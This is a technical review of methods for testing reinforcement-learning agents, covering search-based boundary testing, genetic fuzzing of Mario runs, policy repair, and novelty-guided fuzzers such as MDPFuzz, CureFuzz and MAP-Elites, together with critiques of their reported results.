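Trying an action 22 times from the same state requires returning to that state 22 times. Without saved states, the tester has to replay the run each time, and on slippery ground the replay often fails to reach that state. On the lake, about 35% of ten-step replays avoid every slip, so collecting 22 samples at that depth takes about 63 replays on average. At a depth of 50 steps, it takes about 4,300. Each failed branch might also damage a physical robot.

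Tappler and colleagues write that the tester does not need exact information about states and only needs to know whether a run completed the task, made progress towards it or violated safety. This is true of the safety tests but not of the search, which has to recognise states it has visited before. Otherwise, it could loop forever in any environment where it can return to an earlier state.

### One path through the environment

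All the boundary states lie on a single route. If a level has an upper and a lower path and the search solves it by the upper one, no test begins on the lower one. Lengthening the interval doesn't help, because the interval suite stays on the same trace. Zolfagharian and colleagues also raise this limitation. The 2024 experiments, by three of the original paper's four authors, contain two examples of it.

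The first case comes from the third Mario level, where the search had produced 31 tests. An agent failed many of them, so the experimenters retrained it on safe runs through the places where it had failed. It then failed almost none of the tests, but its reward was still low because it was failing at a point in the level that no test covered. The experimenters found this point by looking at how long the agent's runs lasted, and they added safe runs from that area to the training data. A second round of retraining raised the reward and kept the fail rate low.

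The second comes from a gridworld with three rooms and lava. Some dangerous squares beside the lava were not on the reference trace, so the suite had no tests that began there. The experimenters examined the path of one trained agent and found that it tended to run into those squares.

To reach such squares, Tappler and colleagues changed the tests in 2024 so that the agent takes a random action instead of its own choice 1% of the time. A deterministic policy follows few paths from a given start, and an occasional random step takes it to states it would otherwise miss. About a third of 40-step tests include at least one random action. The tests then cover a wider area around the reference trace, but one random step will rarely take the agent to a different route. The random action may also cause a failure itself, so an agent that keeps its distance from the lava survives more of these tests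 than one that walks along the edge, even if the second agent never makes a mistake of its own.

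## Fuzzing a solved run to reach a wide range of states

Occasional random steps seldom take an agent far from the solved run. To reach more distant states, *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* uses a genetic algorithm that repeatedly rewrites the run, favouring action traces that visit new parts of the level and still earn a good reward.

The framework takes its safety tests from the depth-first search and uses the fuzz traces to measure performance. The tester places the agent partway along a fuzz trace and compares the reward the agent then earns with the reward from the rest of the trace.

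### How the algorithm rewrites a run

The algorithm starts with a population of one, the action trace of the solved run. Each generation then has four steps:

1. Choose parents from the previous generation, with probability proportional to their fitness.
2. Create new traces from them by crossover or mutation.
3. Play each new trace in the game, without the agent, and compute its fitness.
4. Set the fittest one aside as a fuzz trace.

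Crossover picks a random i and joins the first i actions of one parent to the actions after the i-th in another. Mutation alters a single parent by applying one or more of four operators to blocks of actions. *Insert* adds a block at a random point, *remove* deletes one, *change* replaces one, and *append* adds one at the end. After each operator, the algorithm stops with a fixed probability and otherwise applies another.

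For Super Mario Bros., Tappler and colleagues generated 2,500 traces in 50 generations of 50, about a quarter of them by crossover. Blocks were 1 to 15 actions long, and mutation stopped after each operator with probability 0.2. On average, a mutation therefore applies five operators to blocks of eight actions, which affects about 40 actions. This is a large change on the first level, where a run of 280 actions gets close to the end.

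Some operators disturb the run more than others. In the corridor with the flat stretch, changing an action on the flat leaves the later actions correctly timed for the pits. Inserting an action there makes every later action one step late, so the walker will probably fall into the third pit. Crossover can also cause mistimed actions because it joins two runs at the same step number, when the walker may be in a different place in each. Timing errors matter less in Mario levels, which have open ground between the obstacles, but a badly timed jump is still fatal, and Mario probably dies in many of the new traces.

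Keeping one trace per generation, instead of the 50 fittest overall, adds variety because near-identical traces from a single good generation could otherwise fill the list.

### What the fitness formula rewards

With the weights from the experiment, the fitness of a trace is

F = 2 × cov + 1.5 × rew + 1 × (1 − pen).

Here, cov measures how many new states the trace visits, rew is the positive reward it earns, and pen is the negative reward, which comes mostly from time spent in the level. The algorithm divides each by the highest value in the current generation, so all three lie between 0 and 1. Tappler and colleagues gave coverage the largest weight to encourage exploration.

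The coverage term as printed in the paper contains a mistake. Let Old be the set of states that earlier generations visited, and New the set that the current trace visits. The text defines coverage by the number of newly visited states, which is |New \ Old|, the number of states in New but not in Old. The formula has the two sets the other way round, |Old \ New|, which counts the old states that the trace failed to revisit. A run that fell into the first pit would then get one of the highest coverage scores. The intended term is

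cov = |New \ Old| / (the largest |New \ Old| in the generation).

Suppose that trace A mostly follows a familiar route and trace B goes somewhere new:

| Trace | Coverage | Reward | Time penalty | F with coverage weight 2 | F with coverage weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.45 | 1.95 |

A's first score is 2 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.75. B scores higher when the coverage weight is above 0.6. If A and B were the only candidates in their generation, the algorithm would keep B as a fuzz trace and discard A, but A would still have a 44% chance of being picked as a parent.

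B earned about half as much as A in half the time, as a run might if it died midway through the level. The formula doesn't require a fuzz trace to reach the goal, and dying early saves time, although it loses 25 points. The weight on positive reward puts such traces at a disadvantage, but with these settings a run that explores well and then dies can still be the fittest of its generation.

Dividing by the best value in the generation also keeps the pressure to explore high after most of the reachable states are familiar. If the best explorer in the second generation finds 400 new states and the best in the fortieth finds 4, both get a coverage of 1. This holds even if the remaining new states are trivial, which depends on how the tester defines a state. If the tester records Mario's position to the pixel, almost any small delay produces new states without leading to a new situation.

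### Handing over to the agent partway through

The simplest performance test starts the agent at the beginning of the level and compares its average reward with the fuzz traces' average reward. The fuzz traces serve as a benchmark because nobody knows the highest reward an agent could expect to earn. If some sequence of actions earned 2,000 points and the agent earns 1,200, the agent has room to improve. An agent that beats the benchmark may still be far from optimal.

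Tappler and colleagues also propose *robust performance testing*, which starts the agent from many points in the level:

1. Pick a fuzz trace at random and replay its first 20 actions.
2. From the state this leads to, play the rest of the trace ten times and record the average reward.
3. From the same state, let the agent play ten times until the run ends, and record its average reward.
4. Add the reward from the first 20 actions to both averages.

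The tester repeats this for ten randomly chosen traces, then does the same with the first 40 actions, the first 60, and so on, until fewer than ten fuzz traces are long enough. Each prefix length takes 200 runs, half of them by the agent.

Researchers had been starting agents from unfamiliar positions for some years. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) had agents take over from 100 points in a professional player's run of each video game, to test them on states they might not have trained on. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes three ways to reach states that an agent could enter but doesn't when following its own policy. The tester can force a few random actions, use a human's run, or use another agent's. Fuzz traces need neither a human player nor a second agent, and a tester can generate thousands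 of them.

The 2015 procedure counted only the points the agent won after taking over. Robust performance testing includes the prefix's reward in both scores, which makes them converge as the prefix gets longer. Suppose a fuzz trace earns 1,500 points evenly over 300 steps, and the agent earns nothing after it takes over. The agent scores 100 points, or 7% of the benchmark, with a 20-step prefix and 1,400 points, or 93%, with a 280-step prefix, although it has done no better. The results for short prefixes are therefore much more informative than those for long ones, and subtracting the prefix's reward would fix the problem.

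The comparison also slightly favours the fuzz trace. The trace continues from a state its own earlier actions produced, and the algorithm selected it after seeing its score. The agent has to take over from that state, perhaps in the middle of a jump it would never have made. On slippery ground this advantage shrinks because the trace's actions are fixed and don't change after a slip. As future work, Tappler and colleagues suggest fuzzing the policy instead of the trace, which might avoid this weakness.

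### Results in Super Mario Bros.

Fuzzing took a few hours on a laptop. Each agent faced a benchmark built only from moves it could make.

After 20,000 training episodes, no agent came close to the benchmark on the first level. After 80,000, the 2-moves agent beat the benchmark when it took over early in the run, but the other two agents did not. The basic agent had hardly improved. Tappler and colleagues attribute this to its ability to move left, which lets it return to earlier positions and so gives it more situations to learn.

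The results on the second level cast some doubt on that explanation. The basic agent did about as well there as the others, though it could still move left. None of the agents matched the benchmark until very late in the level. More training didn't help, and the 2-moves agent did better after 40,000 episodes than after 80,000. Such reversals could be due to chance if the experiment trained only one agent of each kind.

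The agents that matched the benchmark late in the second level had not necessarily learned to play the end of the level well. The paper notes that the prefix had already taken them past several dangerous places. The agents trained on less frequent rewards also scored well below the benchmark on the first level, except with prefixes longer than 280 actions, where the two scores would be similar anyway.

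The correlation of −0.7 between fail rate and reward may not show that performance tests could replace safety tests, because Tappler and colleagues appear to have measured the reward during the safety tests, not in runs that started from fuzz traces. An agent that dies in a safety test loses 25 points and any further reward, so the two measures would be correlated even if skill in safe parts of the level were unrelated to safety. Taken at face value, a correlation of −0.7 means reward accounts for about half of the variation in fail rates (0.7² = 0.49).

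### Could fuzz traces serve safety tests too?

The safety tests start only on or near the reference trace. Fuzz traces cover more of the level, so starting safety tests from them could expose failures in places the search never visited. But a state partway along a fuzz trace may be bad.

If the rest of the fuzz trace reaches the goal, none of the states before that point is bad. A trace that ends in death can still show that a safety test is passable, if the death comes late enough after the handover. For a 40-step test, the trace needs only 40 steps without a death after the handover.

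Robust performance testing already collects most of the necessary data, since it runs both the agent and the rest of the trace from the same state. A tester could count the cases in which the trace survives but the agent dies. The 2022 paper reports only rewards, which can hide these cases because an agent that collects many points and then falls into a pit may score as well as one that plays slowly and survives.

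Prefixes taken every 20 actions would often start the agent in harmless places, so a tester looking for violations should choose them more carefully. The fuzzed traces that ended in death could help. If a mutated trace ended in death and its parent didn't, the last state they shared has at least one safe continuation and one fatal one. This state resembles those where the depth-first search backtracked, but it may be far from the reference trace. It isn't necessarily a boundary state, because the fatal mistake may have come several actions later.

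Even then, the starting points would descend from a single solved run. Small changes can add up over 50 generations, but only if the intermediate traces are fit enough to become parents. The fuzzer may therefore not find a second route that begins with a long detour through states it has already covered.

### Training agents on fuzz traces

In 2024, Tappler and colleagues used fuzz traces to train agents as well as to test them. They trained the agents with deep Q-learning from demonstrations, in which an agent learns partly from recordings of successful play. Such recordings usually come from people or other agents, but here the genetic algorithm generated 5,000 traces per Mario level, and the researchers kept every one that completed the level.

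The network first trained on the recordings alone for 200,000 updates, with an extra penalty if it did not score the recorded action above the alternatives. It then played the game itself, and half of each later training batch still came from the recordings. The comparison agents used ordinary deep Q-learning for 20,000 episodes. The agents trained on the recordings played 15,000 episodes, which equaled that total when added to the 5,000 fuzzing runs. A third group learned from 50 successful runs per level that one of the researchers had played by hand.

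Fuzz traces made little difference on levels 1 and 4, which have few obstacles. On levels 2 and 3, which have many pits or obstacles close together, ordinary training hardly made progress because an agent exploring by itself seldom gets the timing right. Agents trained with fuzz traces learned to play these levels well. The fuzz traces came close to matching human recordings, even though the method is fully automatic. The human recordings led to slightly higher rewards on levels 1, 2 and 4 and faster learning on level 3, but the results varied more between training runs.

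Fuzzing took between 50 minutes and two hours per level on average, but it usually saved more time than it took. On level 2, the whole process took about 23 hours with fuzz traces and 54 hours without. Level 3 was the exception, taking 7 hours with fuzz traces and 4 without, because the ordinary agents kept dying early, which made their episodes short.

In four gridworlds, training with fuzz traces was 4.45 times as fast overall. Much of this gain came from one task, in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and picks up a box. Training was 11 times as fast on that task and between 1.8 and 2.9 times as fast on the other three. The number of episodes these agents played is unclear, because the text gives 1,500 with recordings and 2,000 without, while the learning curves extend to 20,000.

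### Repairing an agent that fails

In the second part of the 2024 work, safety testing and fuzzing come together. The safety tests identify the places where an agent fails, and the fuzz traces contain examples of how to survive there. The repair works as follows:

1. Test the agent from the boundary states and list the ones where it fails.
2. Go through the successful fuzz traces and keep every step that lies close to a state on the list. In Super Mario Bros., closeness means horizontal distance, with a cutoff of roughly how far Mario travels during a test.
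3. Let the faulty agent play, and record what it does.
4. Retrain the network on a mixture of both sets of data, raising the share of fuzz data gradually from zero to one half.
5. Let the agent play another 5,000 episodes, with fuzz data still in the mixture, and test it again.

The gradual increase is meant to preserve what the agent already does well. To check that the gains didn't come just from extra practice, the experimenters gave the original agent another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training, the same number of runs as two rounds of repair, which use 10,000 episodes and the 5,000 fuzzing runs.

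On level 3, repair reduced the number of failed tests, but ordinary training did not. On level 4, where the agent already earned a high reward, the first round of repair fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere, leaving the agent less safe overall. Testing only the places where the original agent had failed would have made this round look like a success. The second round fixed most of the new failures, but one test out of 16 still failed in three of the five repetitions. Ordinary training also made the agent less safe on this level.

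The gridworld result is harder to interpret because the text and the bar chart are inconsistent. According to the text, repair cut the share of failed tests from 0.16 to 0.0062 in the lava world with three rooms, a 26-fold improvement. But the chart's vertical axis ends at 0.03, too low to show a bar of 0.16. If the correct starting value is 0.016, the improvement was about 2.6-fold. The text also describes a standard deviation of 0.013 after ordinary training as exceptionally high, which fits the smaller value better. Either way, the repaired agent failed less often and reached the goal in fewer steps.

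### How far the repair results go

The main weakness of the repair experiment is that it used the same tests to select the training data and to measure the improvement. An agent could learn to survive near the tested boundary states without becoming safer elsewhere, as seems to have happened in the first round on level 3. A fairer check would hold back some boundary states during repair, or find new ones by running the search with the actions in a different order.

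For the second round on level 3, the experimenters added fuzz data from the place that the tests had missed. They also made the penalty for departing from the recordings ten times as heavy and raised the number of initial updates from 200,000 to 500,000. These changes were reasonable, but they make it hard to tell how well the automatic procedure would have done on its own. The comparison with ordinary training equalises the number of runs in the game but not the computation spent on updating the network.

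The five repetitions of each Mario repair all began with the same faulty agent, so they show how much the outcome of repair varies, but not whether repair works for most faulty agents. More repetitions would have taken a long time. A single Mario experiment takes between 12 hours and three days, according to *Artifact for Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), the page for the published code and data.

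Another approach starts the agent in difficult positions and lets it work out what to do, instead of showing it recorded solutions. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) describes a simple version where some training runs begin from states that other agents reached in the better three quarters of their runs. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, take the starting positions from a fuzzer. Before training, the fuzzer generates 500 or 1,000 pairs of states in which one is an easier version of the other. If the agent earns less reward from the easier state in every repeated run, that state counts as a bug. The researchers repeat the check after every 2% of training, and up to half of the later training runs start from the bugs found so far.

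This needs no solved run, so it could work in environments that the depth-first search can't solve, but the results were mixed. Agents trained this way had clearly fewer bugs than ordinarily trained agents with similar rewards in two of six environments (a lunar lander and a simulated highway) and slightly fewer in two others. In the remaining two, the effect depended on the reward range. Training also produced high-reward agents somewhat less often. Eniser and colleagues suggest that in hard environments, practice on the bugs may make an agent forget how to play from the usual start. They counted bugs in the same pool of states that supplied the training positions, so it is unclear how the agents would do on new ones. Kang and colleagues tested repaired agents with fuzzers other than the one that supplied the repair data, and found that repair usually helped but sometimes introduced new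 failures.

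## Guiding a fuzzer by novelty

Tappler and colleagues derive all their fuzz traces from one solved run, and their fitness formula counts the states that no earlier trace visited. Other fuzzers need no solved run. They change the starting condition, let the agent play from there, and keep the starting conditions that lead to something new. Counting new states gives these fuzzers little guidance in a simulator with continuous states, because almost every state is new.

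### Counting cells

One remedy is to lay a grid over the state space. The tester divides the range of each number in the state into bins, treats all states in a cell as the same, and reports the share of cells that the tests have visited. This works well in two dimensions, where ten bins per dimension make 100 cells and 300 uniformly random tests visit about 95 of them.

BipedalWalker's starting condition consists of 15 numbers, so dividing the range of each into ten bins makes 10¹⁵ cells. Random testing completed 444,764 tests on BipedalWalker in the twelve-hour comparison by Kang and colleagues. Even if each test had landed in a different cell, they would have visited fewer than one cell in a billion. Ten times as many tests would still have visited fewer than five in a billion.

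The percentage also depends on how the tester draws the grid. In BipedalWalker, each of the 15 numbers only selects a type of ground (flat, a pit, steps or a stump), so there are 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. The same tests could have covered up to 0.04% of these, almost a million times the earlier figure, because most of the 10¹⁵ cells correspond to no terrain. Continuous simulators also have impossible states, such as two cars in the same place, but working out how many cells to leave out is much harder there.

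The paper that introduced CureFuzz, *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, measured coverage on three different grids. It compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and with G-Model, the method of *Generative Model-Based Testing on Decision-Making Policies* (2023), which generates starting conditions with a diffusion model and favours those that end in unfamiliar states. For a driving agent in CARLA, the shares of cells visited were:

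| Bins per dimension | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.0024% | 0.01% |

CureFuzz scores about 10% higher than MDPFuzz on the coarsest grid and more than three times as high on the finest. MDPFuzz and G-Model change order twice as the grid gets finer, although their margins of error overlap on the two finer grids. The percentages can't refer to the whole starting condition, which sets the positions and angles of 100 vehicles. Twelve hours of CARLA produce perhaps 400,000 individual states, too few to fill 0.01% of a grid with five or more dimensions and 100 bins per dimension.

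Cell counts can still show which of several methods visited more of a given grid. But they are a poor measure of how much of the state space remains untested, and they give a fuzzer little guidance when almost every test reaches a cell that no earlier test visited. MDPFuzz and its successors therefore score how unusual a run is compared with earlier runs.

### How MDPFuzz scores a run

MDPFuzz begins with two hours of random sampling, which fills the pool with seeds. It then repeats the following steps for twelve hours:

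1. Pick a seed, with probability proportional to its *sensitivity*.
2. Change the seed slightly at random, making sure that the new start is valid.
3. Let the agent play from there for a fixed number of steps, such as 100 for one driving agent and 300 for BipedalWalker.
4. If the agent crashes, record the start as a failure.
5. If it doesn't, add the new start to the pool when the agent earned less reward than it did from the original seed, or when the sequence of states was unfamiliar enough.

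Sensitivity measures how much a small change to a seed, the agent's starting state, affects its reward. MDPFuzz runs the agent from the seed and from a slightly shifted copy, then divides the difference in total reward by the size of the shift. If a shift of 0.5 lowers the reward from 80 to 50, the sensitivity is 30 / 0.5 = 60. MDPFuzz tries seeds with high sensitivity more often because small changes to them lead to very different runs.

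For familiarity, Pang and colleagues estimate a *probability density*, a number that is high where earlier runs have often been and low where they have seldom been. The density of a run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ is

p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × … × p(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)/p(sₙ₋₁).

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the present one. Earlier states don't matter because of the Markov property, so MDPFuzz needs to model only single states and pairs of consecutive states rather than whole runs. For the CARLA agent, a run of 100 states with 17 numbers each contains 1,700 numbers, while a pair of states contains only 34.

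Both models are *Gaussian mixtures*, which approximate a density by adding up several bell-shaped hills. Pang and colleagues used ten hills per model and counted a run as new if its density was below 0.01. In their illustration, a run with a density of 0.008 enters the pool, and the hills then shift and widen to account for it. This raises its density to 0.048, so similar runs no longer count as new. Each calculation took a quarter of a second however many runs came before, whereas comparing a new run with 3,000 stored runs one by one took 157 seconds.

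The score's weakness is that it multiplies many fractions together. Densities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1, so a small difference per step can make the whole run look very rare or very common. If every fraction in a 100-state run is 0.9, their product is about 0.00003, and if every fraction is 1.1, it is about 12,500. When Mazouni and Gotlieb re-implemented the method, most scores were close to zero or infinity, and raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 hardly changed the number of failures.

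MDPFuzz can also miss a strange step when the other steps are familiar. Suppose one fraction is 0.0001 because the car does something it has never done before, and the other 98 are 1.1. The product of all 99 is about 1.1, well above the threshold, so MDPFuzz treats the run as familiar.

### Testing whether the density score helps

Pang and colleagues tested five models. Two were driving agents in CARLA, and the others were for BipedalWalker, the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, and Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. Fuzzing found failures. For one driving agent, two hours of random sampling produced one crash, and the next twelve hours of fuzzing produced about 162.

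To see how much of this was due to the density score, they ran MDPFuzz again with only the reward criterion (an *ablation*). The full version found more crashes in every case. In ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of crashes for the first four hours. After that, the version without the score almost stopped finding crashes, while the full version found 37 more.

They also reported that the density score helped MDPFuzz cover a larger space of state sequences. This evidence is weaker, because they measured coverage with the same kind of Gaussian mixtures that had guided the fuzzer.

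Mazouni and Gotlieb set out to repeat the ablation in 2024. They examined the released code and found several errors:

- In Coop Navi, the pool stored references to the starting states instead of copies. The states changed as the game ran, so the pool filled with the ends of games, and runs from these were very short.
- Also in Coop Navi, the program computed a shifted start to measure sensitivity but never used it.
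- In BipedalWalker, about one mutation in five left the start unchanged.
- The version without the density score existed only for BipedalWalker, where it still spent time computing the density before ignoring it.

They corrected these errors, added the missing comparison versions and ran everything three times. The fuzzer without the density score found more failures than the fuzzer with it in three of the four tasks they repeated. In Coop Navi, the uncorrected code reproduced the density score's original advantage and the corrected code reversed it, which suggests that the errors affected the published result. Pang and colleagues recommended creating the missing versions in a way that computes unneeded densities, so Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original ablation did the same. This would have slowed the comparison fuzzer, but they acknowledge that it doesn't explain the whole difference.

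The exception was CARLA, where the density score did lead to more failures. Removing the score also saved a smaller share of the time there, because the simulator is so slow. The fuzzer without the score needed 16 hours to complete as many tests as MDPFuzz did in 24, while in nearly all the other experiments it needed less than half of MDPFuzz's twelve hours.

When two fuzzers run for the same amount of time, one may find fewer failures because its score is misleading or because the score is slow to calculate. To rule out the second explanation, Mazouni and Gotlieb wrote new versions that followed the published description and gave each method 5,000 tests. They added random testing as a baseline and three more tasks: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Taxi (driving around a grid to collect and deliver a passenger). The fuzzer without the density score found at least as many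 failures as MDPFuzz in all seven tasks. It found 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in ACAS Xu, though its results in ACAS Xu varied a lot between repetitions. MDPFuzz also took more than twice as long in every task except CARLA.

Poorly chosen settings are an unlikely explanation. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of the number of hills and the models' update rate, and none was clearly best.

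The re-implementation differed from the released code in one way that may matter. The released code capped each fraction in the density at 1, so familiar steps could not offset a strange one, and the run with the 0.0001 step would count as new. Pang and colleagues did not describe the cap in their paper, and Mazouni and Gotlieb left it out because they followed the published formula. This difference may partly explain why the density score helped in CARLA with the released code but not with the re-implementation. However, the released code also had the cap in the three tasks where the score did not help.

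The simpler version was still guided, since it chose seeds by sensitivity and kept those that lowered the agent's reward. It beat random testing in six of the seven tasks, so the results don't imply that a fuzzer does better without guidance. The replication shows that adding this particular measure of novelty to reward guidance was not worthwhile, but leaves open whether a better measure would be.

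### Novelty as prediction error

CureFuzz replaces the density with *random network distillation*, a technique researchers first developed to help agents explore during training. It uses two small neural networks with the same structure. The first has fixed random weights and turns each state into a list of numbers. The second is trained to reproduce the first network's output on the states that come up during testing. Its error is small for states similar to those it has trained on and usually large for unfamiliar ones. CureFuzz measures a run's novelty as the average squared error over all the states in the run.

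The fixed network's output has no meaning in itself and only provides a task that the second network can't do well without practice. The networks in the algorithm process states that have already occurred, although *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* at one point describes the method as predicting future states.

Novelty affects the search in two ways. A run that ends without a crash enters the pool if its novelty exceeds a threshold or if it earned less reward than the run from the original seed. Novelty also helps determine which seed CureFuzz picks next, through the weight

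E = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd.

Here, r is the reward, i is the novelty, and d is the distance between the final states of two runs that began almost identically. The constants α, β and γ put the three on comparable scales. Without the last term, a seed with a scaled reward of 1 and no novelty has a weight of 0.37 + 1 = 1.37. Lowering the reward to −1 raises the weight to 3.72, and raising the novelty to 1 instead raises it to 3.09. A seed can therefore get a high weight because the agent did badly from it or because the run was unusual. In MDPFuzz, by contrast, novelty affects only which seeds enter the pool.

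The experiments covered the same five models, with five repetitions of twelve hours each. The average numbers of crashes were:

| Model under test | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz without the novelty score | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 46 | 295 |
| CARLA, imitation of an expert | 86 | 53 | 181 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 46 | 268 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 29 | 85 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 367 | 658 |

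The difference between the last two columns is the best evidence that novelty can help a fuzzer find failures. Adding novelty multiplied the number of crashes by 1.8 to 6.4 and increased the share of cells visited in all five cases.

These results are hard to reconcile with the replication of MDPFuzz, where a fuzzer guided by reward and sensitivity did at least as well as MDPFuzz in every task. CureFuzz without its novelty score is also guided by reward and a form of sensitivity, yet it did much worse than MDPFuzz in four of the five cases. The exponential in CureFuzz's weight may explain this. If two seeds' scaled rewards differ by 5, the reward term of the worse one is 148 times as large, so without the novelty term a few seeds could take up most of the testing time. Novelty may therefore help partly by correcting an imbalance that a simpler fuzzer wouldn't have.

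The comparison with MDPFuzz has its own problem because it reused the released code, in which Mazouni and Gotlieb found errors. The paper also has no random baseline. In Kang and colleagues' later comparison, CureFuzz found fewer failures than random testing in all three environments, though only slightly fewer in CARLA.

CureFuzz's count of distinct crashes has the same problem as the coverage percentages. Two crashes are counted as distinct if they fall into different cells of the grid. For the first CARLA agent on the finest grid, this reduces CureFuzz's 295 crashes to 89. In Coop Navi, which has many more dimensions, almost every crash has a cell to itself, so the count of distinct crashes is nearly the same as the count of all crashes. In BipedalWalker the two counts are identical, so counting distinct crashes provides no information about their variety.

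Coop Navi was also the only task where G-Model found more crashes than CureFuzz, 185 against 85, even though it covered fewer cells. Most of G-Model's crashes began with the agents near the edge of the playing area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out. A tester who chose between the methods by coverage or crash count alone would therefore have either found fewer than half as many crashes or missed most of the playing area.

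### Stopping familiar runs early

SeqDivFuzz uses novelty to save time within a test. According to Mazouni and Gotlieb, it builds on MDPFuzz but drops the density score and adds a separate model that estimates, at certain checkpoints in each run, whether the sequence of states so far differs enough from others. If it doesn't, SeqDivFuzz abandons the run.

The separate model is a *Siamese network*, which processes two sequences with the same weights and estimates how similar they are. It is trained before fuzzing begins. Kang and colleagues describe how SeqDivFuzz compares the current run with a sample of reference runs, called golden sequences, and uses a vote to decide whether to continue.

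If four runs in five stop after a third of their length, the average test takes 0.2 + 0.8/3 = 0.47 of the usual time, and the tester can start about twice as many tests in the same period. This assumes that the comparisons take no time. In a fast simulator they may take more time than they save, and in Kang and colleagues' BipedalWalker experiment SeqDivFuzz completed only about a sixtieth as many tests as random testing.

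Early stopping can also discard failures the tester is looking for. A robot that walks normally for 250 steps and then trips looks like any other walking robot at step 100. The method is better suited to failures that develop gradually or follow from an unusual start than to sudden ones at the end of an ordinary run.

### An archive of different behaviours

All these scores treat each number in the state as potentially important. In *quality-diversity* testing, the tester instead names a few features that describe how the agent behaves. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* uses two features per task. For Lunar Lander, they are the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. For BipedalWalker, they are the robot's average distance from the goal and the average angle of its body. For Taxi, they are the number of actions needed to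 pick up the passenger and the number needed to deliver them.

Two features with 50 bins each make a grid of 2,500 cells, which 5,000 tests can fill to a useful extent. The main algorithm, *MAP-Elites*, stores at most one starting condition in each cell. After an initial round of random tests, it works as follows:

1. Pick a starting condition from the archive and change it slightly.
2. Let the agent play from the new start, and record its behaviour and total reward.
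3. Find the cell for that behaviour. If the cell is empty, store the new start there.
4. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever start earned the agent less reward.

Suppose the archive holds a start from which the spacecraft touches down slowly on the left and earns 200 points. A new start that leads to the same kind of landing but earns only 50 points replaces it. A start that leads to a fast touchdown on the right goes into a different cell, even if it earns 220 points. The archive collects the worst outcome found for each kind of behaviour. Many of these outcomes will not be failures, so the tester filters them with the oracle at the end.

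The paper compares MAP-Elites with *Novelty Search*, which searches only for behaviour far from what it has already found, without using reward. Novelty Search is the only method described here that doesn't take nearness to failure into account. MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and MAP-Elites all combine novelty with low reward. SeqDivFuzz's stopping rule depends only on novelty, but the rest of the fuzzer comes from MDPFuzz.

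Each method ran 5,000 tests per task, with ten repetitions. The median numbers of failures, relative to random testing, were:

| Task | MDPFuzz | Novelty Search | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | +17% | +56% | +30% |
| Lunar Lander | about equal | up to +152% | up to +206% |
| Taxi | −27% | −23% | +12% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing in all three tasks, including Lunar Lander, where neither of Mazouni and Gotlieb's fuzzers had done so. Mazouni and Gotlieb had tested the Lunar Lander agent from four million evenly spaced starts. It failed from about 0.5% of them, and these were concentrated in certain regions. Mutating seeds should have helped to find those regions, and they could not explain why it didn't. MAP-Elites seems to have done better because its grid, based on how the spacecraft lands, gave the search guidance that the fuzzers lacked.

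In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing did. It also found up to 206% more failures in total, so the variety of failures grew roughly in line with their number. In the other two tasks, no method found failures in significantly more cells than random testing did.

A second measure used the average distance from each failure's final state to its three nearest neighbours. In Lunar Lander, the quality-diversity methods' failures were up to 30% closer together by this measure than those of random testing. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the spacecraft touched down in many different places but later hit the same edge of the landscape. In Taxi, MDPFuzz found the fewest failures, but their final states were up to 50% further apart. A developer might care about the variety of landings, which the first measure captures,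 or the variety of crash sites, which the second does.

The choice of features matters most when novelty is the only guide. Across four pairs of features tested on BipedalWalker, MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing, while Novelty Search ranged from about 20% fewer to 90% more. With a well-chosen pair, Novelty Search was the best method in the study, but a tester can't tell in advance which pair that will be. MAP-Elites depends less on the choice because it also uses reward, so it still collects starts that the agent handles badly even with a poor set of cells.

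In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) examine a grid of general features as a way to make a reusable set of tests more varied. The 2024 paper argued that testers should look for varied failures, not just as many as possible. In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues write that testing should aim for both many failures and varied ones.

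### Why new situations are often safe

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz measure how new a situation is to the tester, but it may not be new to the agent. An agent may have encountered a junction thousands of times in training, yet the first test that reaches it still gets a high novelty score. A situation that was rare in training stops counting as new after a few tests, even if the agent handles it badly. A score based on the training data would address this directly, but it would require access to that data, and these tools treat the agent as a black box.

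Many differences between states are also irrelevant to safety. Moving a parked car at the far end of a CARLA street produces a new state but does not make the drive harder. With dozens of such details, nearly every start is new in some respect, so the score no longer separates useful tests from useless ones. Even a small number of features can be misleading. In Taxi, a behaviour is new if the taxi takes an unusual number of actions to collect or deliver the passenger, which may depend more on the length of the journey than on the risk of hitting a wall.

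Another reason is that failures tend to occur close together. Suppose the possible starts form 1,000 regions of equal size, and the agent fails everywhere in ten of them and nowhere else. Once a tester has found one of the ten, every further test there finds a failure, while a test in an untested region finds one less than 1% of the time. Seeking novelty therefore lowers the number of failures per test, but it is the only way to find the other nine regions.

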